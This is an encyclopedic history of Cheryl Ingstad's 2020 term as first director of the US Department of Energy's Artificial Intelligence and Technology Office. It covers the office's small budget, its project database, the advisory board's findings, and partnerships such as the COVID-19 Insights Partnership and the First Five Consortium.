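# Cheryl Ingstad as first director of the US Department of Energy's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office

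## The new office and Ingstad's appointment, September 2019 to February 2020

Cheryl Ingstad was the first director of the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO), which the US Department of Energy (DOE) created in September 2019 to coordinate its work on artificial intelligence. She took office on 4 February 2020 and signed a farewell message that December. Before joining DOE, she worked at the manufacturer 3M, turning AI research into commercial products, and before that in military intelligence. In 2022 she began running a Defense Department innovation network.

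AITO's job was to keep track of AI research that other parts of the department funded and carried out, and to help put the results to use. DOE wanted such an office largely because of how the department is organized.

### A department with AI in many places

DOE has three core missions (energy, science and nuclear security), each with its own under secretary, according to *SEAB Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Working Group* (2020), a report by the department's outside advisers, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board. The National Nuclear Security Administration looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and the Office of Science funds basic research in physics, chemistry, computing and other fields. These headquarters units, called program offices, hold the research budgets, but much of the research happens at 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Argonne.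 Contractors run most of the laboratories, and each laboratory has its own director and specialities.

DOE also had a great deal of the computing power and data that machine learning needs. In September 2019 its laboratories housed four of the world's ten fastest computers, and it was building three "exascale" machines, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, according to the department's *Secretary Perry Stands Up Office for Artificial Intelligence and Technology* (2019).

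AI had spread through the department project by project. Nuclear security researchers trained algorithms to tell earthquakes from explosions, using 10,644 events that seismographs in Utah had recorded. Others adapted neural networks to sort through surveillance-camera images from nuclear sites, a job that international inspectors did by hand. Physicists at Princeton used AI to forecast the disruptions that can halt a fusion reaction. In *What They Are Saying* (2019), a collection of comments published by DOE, the director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted more than a hundred AI projects at that lab alone.

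Nobody seems to have had a firm count of the Department of Energy's AI projects. AITO's first inventory listed over 300, but the survey behind it initially left out the laboratories. In the department's January 2020 newsletter, Dan Brouillette, by then Secretary of Energy, put the figure for the department and its laboratories at more than 600.

A working group of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board talked to DOE's leaders and visited four of the 17 laboratories. It found that the department had no system for sharing data, models, algorithms or lessons among these projects, so many of them started from a "blank sheet of paper". Researchers told the group that they had to become AI experts to do their main work, and that a central source of expertise and data would help them move faster. Most of them did AI work in addition to the job they had trained for.

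This is the best available account of why DOE needed a coordinator, but it doesn't explain why DOE created AITO. The group delivered its preliminary findings in March 2020, when the office was already six months old. It is also slightly unclear whether the study or the office began first. The board dated its working group to October 2019, but Ingstad later wrote that the study had started before AITO existed. Four of 17 laboratories is a small sample, but the complaints came from people running the projects, who had no obvious reason to invent them.

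### Perry's "coordinating hub"

Energy Secretary Rick Perry announced AITO on Friday, 6 September 2019, at a summit in California. He was on stage with Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, according to Nextgov's *Energy Unveils Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office*. The press release and the news coverage both give the 6th as the date of the announcement, but the advisory board's report puts it on the 5th, which DOE's later publications give as the date the office was created. Most likely, DOE established the office on the Thursday and announced it on the Friday.

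In the release, the Department of Energy described AITO as a "coordinating hub for the work being done across the DOE enterprise". Perry said it would concentrate existing efforts and help AI researchers get access to federal data, models and supercomputers. The official mission, printed in full in ASME's *Department of Energy Announces New Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office*, was to "accelerate the delivery of AI-enabled capabilities", scale up AI across the department, "synchronize" its AI activities, expand partnerships and support American leadership. In plain terms, the office was to find out who was doing what, cut duplication, and move tools from research into daily use.

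In February 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative and directed federal agencies to promote AI research and adoption. DOE presented AITO as part of its response to the order. Kratsios praised the office at the summit because, he said, AI does not sit "in a silo" and cuts across everything agencies do. This was also the practical argument for having a coordinator.

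FedScoop's *DOE creates an AI office to capitalize on the technology's 'Golden Age'* noted that few details were available beyond the office's mission, and cited an unnamed source who said it had a staff of nine on loan from elsewhere in the department. The office's work covered all three of the department's missions, but it reported to Paul Dabbar, the Under Secretary for Science, who was in charge of only one of them.

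A week later DOE published its collection of reactions as publicity for the office, and all of them were favourable. Most of the laboratory directors described AI work that their own laboratories were already doing and said they looked forward to working with AITO. Only a few mentioned coordination as something they lacked. The director of the National Energy Technology Laboratory, for instance, said the office would help it coordinate across the department. The laboratories had built their AI programs without AITO and could presumably continue them without it.

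### What the office could and could not do

AITO was not the source of DOE's AI funding. In October 2019, a month after AITO's creation, DOE leaders announced new AI funding at a summit in Chicago, including $13 million that the Office of Science would spend on making AI more useful to researchers, and up to $35 million for tools to change how advanced nuclear reactors are run and maintained. The Department of Energy's October 2019 newsletter does not list AITO as a funder of either.

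That autumn, DOE officials expected to ask Congress for a much larger sum, $3 billion to $4 billion over ten years, to speed up scientific discovery with AI, according to *DOE readies multibillion-dollar AI push*, a *Science* news story reposted by Kearney (2019). The department was spending about as much on its exascale computers. A coordinator can greatly influence how such money is spent, but only if the people who control it have some reason to take the coordinator's advice.

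AITO's mission concerned DOE's own use and development of AI, and it had no power over what private companies built or sold. The advisers suggested in March 2020 that AI at DOE would eventually need "assessment, inspection, regulation functions". Ingstad agreed in a memo the next month, which the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board reprinted, and wrote that the document setting out AITO's authorities was still "in concurrence", meaning it was circulating in the department for approval. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Cheryl Ingstad*, a later official biography, credits her with getting the office's directives and authorities approved. Together, these sources show that she started the job without settled formal powers, even over projects inside DOE.

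DOE meanwhile described the office's role in increasingly broad terms. In September it called AITO a "coordinating hub". In January Brouillette said the office would "oversee and coordinate all current and future AI activities at DOE", and by February DOE was calling it the "central body responsible for" developing, coordinating and applying AI. Overseeing implies more authority than coordinating, but no public document from those months shows that AITO had the power to stop or redirect a project.

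### Five months without a director

DOE's newsletters from September to February named neither a director nor an acting director of AITO, so they don't show who did the office's daily work. Dabbar supervised the office, writing in the opening message of the first newsletter after its founding, the Department of Energy's *Accelerating American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that it "will directly report to me".

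The most likely candidate is Dimitri Kusnezov, a theoretical nuclear physicist and former chief scientist of the National Nuclear Security Administration. He was already DOE's Deputy Under Secretary for Artificial Intelligence and Technology when he spoke at a seminar of the nonprofit NTI in May 2019, four months before AITO existed. He still held that title in December, according to NDIA's *Dr. Dimitri Kusnezov* (2019), a speaker's biography for a defense industry breakfast. A later curriculum vitae, JST's *Dimitri Kusnezov*, says that he led DOE's AI efforts, "including creating a new AI Office". MeriTalk reported that the White House used nearly the same words when President Biden nominated him to another post in 2021.

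So Kusnezov has a good claim to have built AITO, or at least to have started it. But none of these biographies calls him its director, and the two that credit him with creating it are worded so similarly that they probably share a source. He may have run the office in practice as deputy under secretary, or the staff on loan may have reported directly to Dabbar. The available evidence does not show which.

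In the meantime, the office sent people to CES, the consumer electronics show, in January 2020 and handled the advisers' questions to the rest of the department. Perry, who had founded the office, wrote what reads as a farewell in the Department of Energy's November 2019 newsletter. He called AITO "one of my proudest achievements" and left the rest to his readers: "now that's up to you". His deputy, Brouillette, succeeded him as Secretary, and the new director would work for Brouillette.

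As Deputy Secretary, Brouillette had written that the biggest "game-changer" might be for the government to use AI in its own operations to cut redundancy, waste and fraud. In his first newsletter as Secretary, he named procurement, the agencies that sell power from federal dams, and infrastructure permit reviews as places to start.

### Ingstad's background and the case for her

Dabbar swore Ingstad in on Tuesday, 4 February 2020, and DOE announced it two days later in *Cheryl Ingstad Sworn in as Director of DOE's Artificial Intelligence & Technology* (2020). She had moved to Washington from Minnesota, where 3M has its headquarters. At 3M she led efforts to commercialize research in AI and machine learning. DVIDS, the Defense Department's media service, later reported that this work was for a business unit with revenue of $12 billion. The official accounts of her career do not name a product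 that came out of it.

Her earlier career was in defense. Nextgov's *Energy Names Inaugural Director of New Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office*, drawing on her LinkedIn profile, described her as an Army veteran with experience in the Defense Department's cyber operations. At the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies intelligence to the military, she worked in the Information Operations Branch. (Information operations aim to influence or disrupt an adversary's decisions through information and the systems that carry it.) It is unclear whether she led the branch. DOE called her "an early leader in" it, while FedScoop's *Energy's AI office names first director* said she had led it. According to DVIDS, she directed intelligence operations and built new capabilities in joint information operations, which is consistent with either description.

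Ingstad had a bachelor's degree in foreign service from Georgetown University and a master's in international economics and international relations from Johns Hopkins, according to the National Security Innovation Network (2022). Her official Department of Energy biography, *Cheryl Ingstad*, also lists Army courses for signal officers and in intelligence analysis. Unlike Kusnezov, she was not a research scientist. That need not have been a handicap in an office meant to get other people's research adopted, and it may have been why she was hired. But she would have to ask laboratory scientists to share their work without being one of them.

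Brouillette explained the choice in the swearing-in release, citing Ingstad's "proven public and private sector leadership" with technologies that cut across fields, "at the nexus of energy and national security". Her record fits the leadership claim well enough but fits the rest less well, since the official biographies show extensive national security work and no previous job in energy. Brouillette did not cite a particular accomplishment, and DOE did not describe how it searched for a director or who else it considered.

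### The message of 7 February

Three days after the ceremony, Ingstad published her first public statement as director, in *A Message From Leadership* (Ingstad, 2020). Four days later, the Department of Energy reused it almost word for word to open its February 2020 newsletter. The statement is short, and most of its ideas were already circulating at the department.

Ingstad quoted Brouillette as saying that the country was in "a race for AI supremacy" that "America MUST WIN". Perry had earlier described an "epic race for AI supremacy" in *Secretary Perry Addresses the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a speech to a federal advisory body. He named China and Russia as the rivals, compared the moment to the Manhattan Project and asked his audience to imagine an enemy getting the atomic bomb first. Ingstad did not name the rivals. Neither she nor Perry explained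 what winning would mean or how anyone would know it had happened. A month later, the advisory board's co-chairs compared planned Chinese spending of $30 billion a year with roughly $2 billion a year by 2022 for the US government outside defense, though spending figures don't show who has the better technology.

Ingstad also wrote of a duty to shape AI "as a force for good", a phrase that Brouillette had used in January and again at her swearing-in. She wanted AI to reflect American values and to preserve "our respect for human rights and dignity". Perry directed the equivalent passage in his speech at the surveillance state he accused China of building. Hers reads more like a standard for DOE itself, which would be the more demanding interpretation, but she proposed no rule or review for judging whether DOE projects met it. Wanting to win a race is also in tension with wanting, as she put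 it, to use the tool wisely. Being careful can slow the work, and she did not say in the message what DOE should do when that happens.

Only the part of Ingstad's welcome note about partnership had some practical content. "DOE cannot do it alone," she wrote, and she listed other agencies, private industry, universities and allies abroad as the partners it would need. She named no specific partner, and the note contains no budget, deadline or project. Brouillette had been more specific in his January newsletter, where he discussed procurement and permits. Perhaps a note from a director's first week should not be expected to contain commitments, and Ingstad may have had none to announce while the office's authorities were still unsettled.

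As a first follow-up, AITO hosted a half-day meeting before the end of February with science attachés from several embassies. The meeting covered possible joint work and shared concerns about data security, privacy, bias and attacks on AI systems. Ingstad described it in the Department of Energy's March 2020 newsletter and promised a second meeting within months. She also wrote that her priority would be to get beyond AI's "potential and aspirational benefits" and to speak more often "in the past tense" about what DOE had done with it, a goal that was not in the February message.

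## Building the office and coordinating AI inside the department, 2020

Ingstad first had to build an office that could influence DOE's AI work. She had a few staff, a small budget and a draft list of powers that had not yet been approved.

### Money and staff

For fiscal 2020, which ended that September, AITO had a budget of $2.5 million that funded seven full-time posts, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2021 Congressional Budget Request* (2020). It is unclear how many of the nine people originally on loan to the office moved into those posts. Salaries and benefits took $2 million, leaving $100,000 for travel, $200,000 for contractors and $200,000 for everything else, from office space and phones to AI training materials for DOE staff.

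In February 2020, the month Ingstad arrived, DOE asked Congress for $4.9 million and 12 staff for the office for fiscal 2021. The largest increase was for contractors, who would have received $1.3 million for work that included helping to coordinate data and AI test facilities across the laboratories. All of the money came under "program direction", the budget term for the cost of running an office, so none of it was for research grants. The office's request was about one dollar in every 7,200 that DOE requested that year.

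Congress refused the increase DOE had requested and gave AITO another $2.5 million. The money was for personnel only, with nothing "for programmatic purposes", according to Congress's official explanation of the spending law, *Division D-Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2021*. DOE was to keep running its AI programs through the program offices. Congress set aside at least $100 million for AI and machine learning at one of them, the Office of Science, forty times AITO's budget. In her farewell message, Ingstad listed "bipartisan support for funding" among the office's achievements, though its funding had held steady rather than grown.

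Ingstad expected a "multiplier effect" from other offices' money. For example, if two program offices each planned to spend $1 million on similar image-recognition software and AITO persuaded them to build one tool together, it would influence $2 million of spending while contributing only staff time. The office's six-point plan of action, which the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board reprinted, accordingly included "jointly funded AI partnerships".

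AITO needed the program offices' cooperation. An office with its own research funds can pay a laboratory to join a shared project, whereas AITO could offer only information, introductions and whatever backing the Secretary gave it. DOE does not seem to have published any estimate of how much of other offices' money AITO influenced.

### The "directives and authorities"

Formal powers could have made up for some of the missing money. In her farewell message to the Department of Energy's newsletter readers, Ingstad wrote that AITO had gained "the necessary directives and authorities" from the Secretary to coordinate AI work at the program offices and laboratories. The National Security Innovation Network later described these as the office's charter. The charter was still circulating in the department for approval in April 2020, so Brouillette presumably approved it between then and December.

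The charter does not appear to be public. In December 2020, the Department of Energy's web page *About the Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* gave AITO's vision and mission but did not list its powers. It is therefore unclear whether AITO could require a laboratory to register its AI projects, or a program office to consult it before funding one.

In its budget papers, DOE told Congress that program offices and laboratories would "engage AITO in oversight of funded AI projects for transparency and shared learning". The President's budget for 2021 made AITO responsible for "Department-wide guidance and oversight on AI". These descriptions seem to give AITO a right to know about projects and comment on them, probably after someone else had decided to fund them. Neither includes a veto. Congress told the Secretary to lead the coordination of the program offices, which suggests that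 any authority AITO had over them was the Secretary's.

Ingstad's April memo to the advisers also suggests that the charter was fairly modest. She wrote that regulating AI at DOE would require more authority and that AITO "could explore broader needs beyond what has been drafted". She may have won more authority before the charter was final, but no public source shows that she did.

AITO's stated ambitions grew during 2020. Early in the year, its vision was to turn DOE into "a world-leading AI enterprise". By December, it was to make DOE the US government's "lead agency in the civilian use" of AI. That would have required other civilian agencies to agree, since a charter from the Secretary of Energy could not bind them.

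### AIX, the project database

AITO's most tangible product was the Artificial Intelligence Exchange (AIX), an internal database of the department's AI projects. Margaret Lentz of AITO developed it with Pamela Isom and Wende Wiles from the DOE chief information officer's office, and the three shared a government award for it, according to the department's *AI @ DOE Newsletter (June 2020)*. Isom later became AITO's director.

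AIX began as a collection of project summaries from the program offices, with people to contact about the work. Around the same time, DOE's offices gave the Secretary's advisers similar summaries, which typically included a title, a paragraph of description, the project's goals and a contact. One project was to have an automated forklift fetch drums of radioactive material and take them to an unloading station. It used technology already on the market, which is useful information for others in DOE who handle dangerous drums.

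AITO planned to use the collection to check that projects fitted the department's goals and to find gaps that no office was filling. It could also put offices in touch if they were working on the same problem, and if a tool worked well in one place, AITO could suggest it to others. In the budget request, the Department of Energy described the purpose as "to replicate successful AI solutions and to eliminate duplication of efforts".

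The advisers' report describes two projects whose teams could easily have found each other through a searchable list. One nuclear security office was paying Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Sandia to develop machine learning that could find signs of diverted nuclear material or misused facilities. Another office in the same agency was studying two machine-learning methods for spotting anomalies at enrichment and reprocessing plants. The projects were not necessarily duplicates, since the second examined what the methods could do for inspectors, but the teams would probably have wanted to know about each other. It is unknown whether AIX ever connected them.

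AITO used the inventory early on to compare DOE's work with White House policy, and concluded that the department's projects supported seven of the government's eight strategic priorities for AI. This comparison was useful for reporting to the White House but did little for researchers who needed working models. The advisers had complained that researchers couldn't get access to each other's data, models and algorithms. Researchers could use the inventory's summaries and contacts to find out whom to ask, but the contacts still had to be willing to share.

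The size of AIX is uncertain. In June, when the first count of about 300 was already out of date, Ingstad wrote that the database "will help us catalog and support" more than 600 projects. Brouillette had used the same figure in January, so it may have been an estimate of how many projects existed, not all of which were in AIX yet. The figure of 700 comes from the National Security Innovation Network's 2022 announcement of Ingstad's next government job. It credited her team with a system to "track, prioritize and share best practices from" that many projects, but did not date the number or break it down. The most likely explanation for the increase is that the laboratories kept adding entries, but a looser definition of an AI project would have had the same effect.

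In September 2021, nine months after Ingstad left, the Department of Energy's *AITO Program Plan* (2021) still listed improving AIX's "system and processes" as a key activity. DOE evidently thought the database was worth keeping but needed work. AIX was a real achievement as an inventory, but the case that it cut duplication is much weaker. None of the public accounts names a project that DOE merged or dropped because of AIX, or a tool that one laboratory found through it and adopted.

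### The draft strategy and the working group

The first item in AITO's plan was a department-wide AI strategy to set priorities and address obstacles to adoption. By August 2020, a draft covered "virtually every aspect of the department" but was still under review, according to FedScoop's *Energy planning first AI training module for the fall*. Ingstad said at an online event that she also planned to chair an AI working group, which would share good practice and supply dashboards to inform changes elsewhere.

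The National Security Innovation Network later credited Ingstad's team with having "created the department's AI strategy". The team did draft one, but it is doubtful that DOE adopted it while she was there. Her farewell message covers the budget, the charter, AIX, the training plans and several partnerships, but not a strategy, which she would probably have mentioned if the Secretary had just approved one. She didn't mention the working group or the dashboards either, and there is no public sign that the group met in 2020.

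AITO had also promised workshops where program offices, laboratories and companies would work out future directions for AI. DOE's science, nuclear security and applied energy offices held a series of roundtables with AITO, according to the *AI@DOE Interim Executive Report*, but these ran from December 2021 to February 2022, a year after Ingstad left.

### Training staff and finding experts

Ingstad's workforce plan had separate parts for ordinary employees and specialists. For ordinary employees, AITO began to develop online courses and seminars that would explain AI to laypeople, encourage them to consider how it might help in their jobs and prepare them for the ethical and legal questions it raises. For specialists, it planned to recruit through internships, scholarships, fellowships, exchanges and visiting professorships at the laboratories. She described the plan in the Department of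 Energy's *AI @ DOE Newsletter (July 2020)* (2020), which also advertised jobs at AITO.

The laboratories' scientists did not quite fit either group, because they had the technical background to learn machine learning but many didn't want to make a career of it. Ingstad said at the August event that they wanted to work in their own specialties without having to become AI experts to use the tools or look after their data. The advisers had heard much the same on their laboratory visits.

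Her solution was to put data managers and AI experts alongside the scientists. AITO planned to find them through what she called a "conversion" of technically skilled employees who would be happy to specialize in AI. This seems a sensible division of labour, since a materials scientist could keep to materials science while a colleague who liked working with data looked after the models. But AITO did not employ these people. A laboratory or program office would have had to give up some of a good employee's time, or create a post, on AITO's advice, and AITO could not pay for either.

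The training courses were easier to deliver. Ingstad said in August that the first would come out in the fall, with later modules to follow in cooperation with the 17 laboratories. In September the Department of Energy told newsletter readers that AITO was "on track" to meet that date, though in the same issue Ingstad promised more information only "in the coming months". In her December farewell she reported "great progress" on "developing" training curricula, so the first module had probably not come out by then. She gave no numbers for recruits or converted employees.

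Lack of money may have been part of the reason. In 2020, $200,000 had to cover the office's training, rent and computers. DOE asked for $800,000 for these items in 2021, but Congress funded only personnel. In the same law, Congress told DOE to form a group to help universities develop AI courses for future scientists, and gave the job to the Office of Science, the laboratories and a consortium of universities, but not to AITO.

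### The advisers' memorandum of August 2020

The Secretary's advisers finished their study on 10 August 2020, when AITO was 11 months old. Their memorandum named three problems. The first was the lack of a system for sharing AI work, which they had already reported in March. AIX existed by then, and the advisers had reprinted AITO's description of it, so they evidently did not think it was enough.

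The second problem was security. In March the group had observed that cybersecurity was "only a secondary or tangential concern" in current AI projects. By August it was warning that the lack of attention "threatens our entire national security apparatus". The memorandum does not describe an attack on a DOE system that would explain the stronger language. But in the meantime, the Defense Department's inspector general had audited that department's coordinating body, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and found that the center and its contractors had failed to protect the data they used for AI. The advisers called this a "wake-up call" and recommended that DOE write a guide to classifying and protecting its own AI data and algorithms. Visits to four laboratories and an audit of another department are enough to justify a guide, but they are thin evidence of a threat to the whole national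 security apparatus.

Third, the advisers found no clear career path at DOE for people who wanted to specialize in AI, and predicted that such people would be "hard to recruit and impossible to retain". This was especially a problem for Ingstad's conversion plan, since employees who switched to AI would need AI jobs to move into. The advisers wanted defined AI careers with set requirements for education and training. They suggested the Defense Department's acquisition workforce, for which Congress had passed a special law three decades earlier, as a possible model.

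Their main recommendation was a "DOE-wide AI Capability", an organization that would keep an accurate count of AI projects, advise researchers on tools, run a central data store and employ experts any scientist could consult. In the March version, it would have a central facility and an office in every laboratory.

Ingstad had agreed with much of this in her April reply and supported a hub with branches. But she thought that too much centralization "could come at the cost of separating specialists from their missions". On this view, someone who builds AI for the power grid should work alongside the people who know the grid. The laboratory offices would have partly addressed her concern. The advisers argued that scattered projects kept starting from nothing, and in August they still wanted to "centralize AI expertise in an organization".

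The advisers did not say whether that organization should be AITO. Ingstad had argued in April that the new body's powers and duties could become part of AITO's mission, and had asked for guidance on the office's authorities. Neither the findings nor the recommendations in the August memorandum mention AITO by name. The advisers wrote that DOE, which had set up AITO the year before, lacked a coordinated AI strategy "embedded in an institutional home able to operationalize" it.

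They may have meant that AITO should grow into the role, or that DOE needed something new. Either way, they asked for several things that AITO did not have, including a long-term funding commitment. They also insisted that the new body cover the defense and applied energy laboratories as well as the science ones, and thought it would probably need to involve all three under secretaries, whereas AITO reported to only one.

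The advisers wrote that any such effort should be judged by the resources people committed to it. They urged DOE to find "significant funding" in its own budget first and accepted that this would leave less for other priorities, but did not say how much the organization needed or which programs should lose money.

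## Partnerships with other agencies, laboratories and companies, 2020

Partners outside the department could provide what AITO's small budget could not buy, such as data, software and engineers' time. By August 2020 the office had approached allied governments, companies, universities and other federal agencies.

### Embassies and a call for ideas

AITO started with allied countries, holding a half-day meeting with embassy science attachés in February 2020 that it called its "First International AI Dialogue". In the Department of Energy's March newsletter, Ingstad wrote of partnerships with "fellow freedom-loving nations", but she did not name the countries that attended or report any agreement or joint project. The pandemic closed much of Washington a few weeks after the meeting, and it is unclear whether AITO ever held the second dialogue she had promised.

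On 10 June AITO issued its first request for information (RFI), a formal call for outside views that awards no money. Companies, universities and the national laboratories had a month to reply. The office wanted advice on a possible "grand challenge" in AI, according to Nextgov's *Energy Explores the Potential of an Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenge* (2020). A grand challenge is an open competition to solve a hard technical problem set by a sponsor, usually for a prize.

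AITO named four areas where it hoped for breakthroughs:

- new ways for AI to learn, for example from small or unlabeled sets of data
- trustworthy AI, including algorithms that resist tampering and can explain their reasoning
- uses of adversarial AI and defenses against it
- better tools for managing and sharing data

The RFI asked respondents to connect at least one of these to a national problem such as cancer, epidemics or the reliability of the power grid. Its five questions included which topics would make good challenges, how the respondent would design one, and which promising technologies AITO had left out. Ingstad told readers of the Department of Energy's July newsletter that she wanted to know which technologies and applications would "drive American AI Leadership in the future". The RFI covered so much of the field that AITO probably had no particular contest in mind yet.

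The model was a 2004 race that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, held for driverless vehicles across 142 miles of desert. No team finished or claimed the $1 million prize, but the race helped start the self-driving car industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Energy Department*. DARPA's contests also attract entrants because the military can buy what the winners make. After ForAllSecure won a 2016 contest in automated cyber defense, the Defense Department gave the company agreements worth $6.3 million and then a $45 million contract.

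AITO could offer nothing comparable, since a $1 million prize would have taken 40% of its budget for the year. Bloomberg Government reported that DOE as a whole expected to spend about $162 million on AI research and development in fiscal 2020. A program office could therefore have paid for a challenge if AITO had persuaded it to. It is unclear whether any did, or what AITO learned from the replies.

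### The COVID-19 Insights Partnership

On 28 July 2020 DOE and the departments of Health and Human Services (HHS) and Veterans Affairs (VA) announced that they would use DOE's supercomputers and AI to study health data on COVID-19. The research would cover vaccines, treatments and the virus, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE, HHS, VA Announce COVID-19 Insights Partnership* (2020).

Ramoni, Klote and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Insights Partnership*, write that the partnership began in March 2020, four months before the press release, and that VA's research office first suggested it. They worked for the agencies involved, but their account is much more specific than the release.

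VA had most of the data. It runs a national health system whose records go back decades for some patients, so researchers could see what conditions people had before they caught the virus, which drugs they took and whether they died. By February 2021 its data warehouse held records of about a million patients tested for COVID-19, more than 110,000 of whom had tested positive. VA knew of another 60,000 cases among its patients for which its system had no test. To fill in those records, the partners were negotiating with the Defense Department and the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans.

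HHS contributed the legal right to combine the records. Privacy law generally stops federal agencies from sharing identifiable medical records without the patient's permission, but it makes an exception for public health authorities such as HHS. Ramoni and colleagues wrote that researchers had often considered pooling such records across agencies, but that nobody had previously found a workable way to do it.

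The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was to own a new database, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee would build and maintain. Oak Ridge could use names and Social Security numbers to match a person's records from different agencies and remove duplicates. HHS did not plan to look people up by name once the database was in use, according to its *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2020). It also wanted records of people who had not tested positive, for comparison, and data on location and population density.

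A task force set up by the National Security Council, with members from the council and the three departments, controlled access. It met daily at first and later twice a week. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent it questions, and the task force decided which ones the researchers would work on and in what order. An ethics board also had to approve each study. VA also recommended that HHS release only data stripped of identifying details, and that agencies that had contributed no data, except DOE, never see the identifiable records.

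The analysis was to run on Oak Ridge's Summit, then the fastest supercomputer in the United States. Summit could do 200 quadrillion calculations a second, and up to 16 times as many in the less precise arithmetic that is good enough for machine learning. Researchers hoped to learn which treatments had worked, how the disease spread and how patients' genes affected it. Much of the difficulty was in getting a computer to combine different kinds of records, such as scanned documents, database entries, images and genetic data.

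AITO's role in the partnership is poorly documented. DOE did not mention the office in the July announcement, and neither did Ramoni and colleagues in their paper. DOE had a representative on the task force, but it is unclear which office that person came from. The main evidence that AITO was involved is DOE's August newsletter, where Ingstad presented the partnership as one of the "recent exciting announcements our office has made" but credited DOE as a whole with the agreement. AITO may have helped to arrange the partnership, but the idea came from VA, the computer came from Oak Ridge, and the two had been working together since 2016.

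Ingstad also wrote that the partnership was "already showing great progress" and that she expected early findings soon. At about the same time, Federal News Network asked Bronson Messer, Oak Ridge's director of science, in an interview whether the partners knew which types of data they would load. He said "that's still being worked out".

These statements are compatible, because the findings did not depend on the new database. Ramoni and colleagues credited the partnership with several studies. In one, Oak Ridge researchers proposed that the virus upsets the bradykinin system, which helps control blood pressure by making blood vessels more or less leaky. Messer said this could explain why some patients felt as if they were drowning. Other researchers used VA records to compare testing and death rates by race and ethnicity, predict which patients would die within 30 days, and find out whether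 hydroxychloroquine worked. Another study found that patients benefited from anti-clotting drugs given when they first entered hospital.

This work was useful, but the researchers did it under agreements VA and DOE already had. Oak Ridge kept a copy of VA's health records and genetic data from veterans under the agencies' 2016 collaboration, and researchers with approval used these data when the pandemic came. Most of these studies would probably have gone ahead without the July announcement.

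The best evidence of practical use is the data VA sent to the FDA, though this work probably did not need a supercomputer. VA sent daily reports on its COVID-19 cases and regular summaries of the drugs its doctors were prescribing, which could help the FDA predict shortages of medicines and ventilators. Ramoni and colleagues called this information "critical at the start of the pandemic".

The shared database would have been the new part, but the paper still described it in the future tense when it went to press in 2021. It is unclear whether HHS finished the database.

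### The First Five Consortium

On 18 August 2020, AITO announced the First Five Consortium, which it co-chaired with Microsoft. The consortium was to develop AI tools for firefighters, rescue teams and others who respond to natural disasters. Its name refers to the first five minutes of a disaster, which responders had told the founders were the most important.

The idea for the consortium came out of a White House forum on disaster response that January, hosted by Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff. DOE then looked for projects and partners, according to Nextgov's *Energy Department, Microsoft Set Up Consortium to Produce AI-Enabled Tools* (2020). The article listed 11 early members, including AT&T, the mapping company Esri, Texas A&M University, the Defense Department, the federal weather and oceans agency NOAA, and DOE's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state.

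Members pledged "in-kind support", such as staff time, software or data, instead of paying into a common fund. This suited an office with almost no project money. The members' commitment is hard to measure because neither DOE nor Microsoft put a value on the pledges. Microsoft's *Department of Energy announces the First Five Consortium* mentions a new team for critical infrastructure that would "explore avenues" for using AI and other technologies in disasters, but Microsoft did not promise a particular product.

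The plans covered wildfires, hurricanes and tornadoes, search and rescue, and damage maps showing which roads people could still use to get in and out, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Tools to Help First Responders Save Lives, Property*. Sensors in the field would send data to the cloud, where software would turn it into information a commander could use, such as a forecast of a fire's path. Responders could submit problems through a website, where organizations could also apply to join. Ingstad told reporters that AI could "help save lives", and later in August she wrote that the consortium was growing.

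Jermon Bafaty, a White House fellow working at DOE, told Nextgov he hoped that within a year the members' tools would be in use across the country and would have significantly reduced deaths and property losses. This goal was ambitious, since the group had not yet discussed rules for handling data or whether its tools would share a cloud system.

### From drone video to satellite maps

First Five had a head start because the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) had spent more than a year on tools for wildfires and floods, and Pacific Northwest was already adapting its work for wider use.

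According to the JAIC (2019), the wildfire tool's software was meant to pick out burning areas in video from a drone flying over the fire and send their positions to a map on firefighters' phones. The JAIC planned to test the system with the California National Guard that fall and then offer it to Guard units in other states. By August 2020 it had built the tool with the Guard and the state's fire department, and was close to finishing a second one that used satellite and aircraft images to find flooded land.

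The JAIC gave two different accounts of how often firefighters received new maps before the fire tool. In 2019 it wrote that they often got them only once or twice a day, and that the maps could be eight or more hours old when they arrived. A year later its spokesman told reporters that crews had usually received an update every hour. Both may have been true of different fires, but an almost live map is a much bigger improvement over one or two maps a day than over hourly updates. The JAIC does not seem to have published results from the California test.

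By then the center was shifting its focus to warfighting. In July 2020 its acting director, Nand Mulchandani, said it was spending more on warfighting that year than on all its other missions combined (C4ISRNET, *Pentagon AI center shifts focus to joint warfighting operations*, 2020). In May it had awarded the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year order for warfighting work worth up to $800 million. FedScoop later described wildfire tracking as one of a handful of early JAIC projects with no direct connection to combat.

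This is probably why the JAIC was glad to have DOE take over its disaster work. Mulchandani also told National Defense magazine that the center was meant to get a prototype going and then hand it to someone who could expand it, and he called its humanitarian projects "starter" projects. So the JAIC might have passed the tools on anyway, though perhaps not so soon.

The story is less clear at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, because it already had its own disaster tool. According to *Andre Coleman, PhD*, the laboratory's profile of the project's leader, its researchers began work in 2014 on what became Rapid Analytics for Disaster Response (RADR), after a request from the Department of Homeland Security. RADR compared satellite images from before and after a storm to find changes. Officials used an early version in the 2016 hurricane season to look for damage to power grids and fuel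 facilities.

By June 2021, Coleman's team belonged to First Five and was expanding RADR, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported in *Disaster Response and Mitigation in an AI World* (2021). The team had added infrared images, which can show a fire through smoke, and was adding photographs from social media. It was also combining the images with wind and vegetation data to predict a fire's path. The wildfire version became known as RADR-Fire.

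The laboratory listed AITO, the JAIC, Homeland Security, another DOE office and itself among the sponsors. It did not say how much each paid. AITO's share was probably small, given its budget, and may have been mostly staff time.

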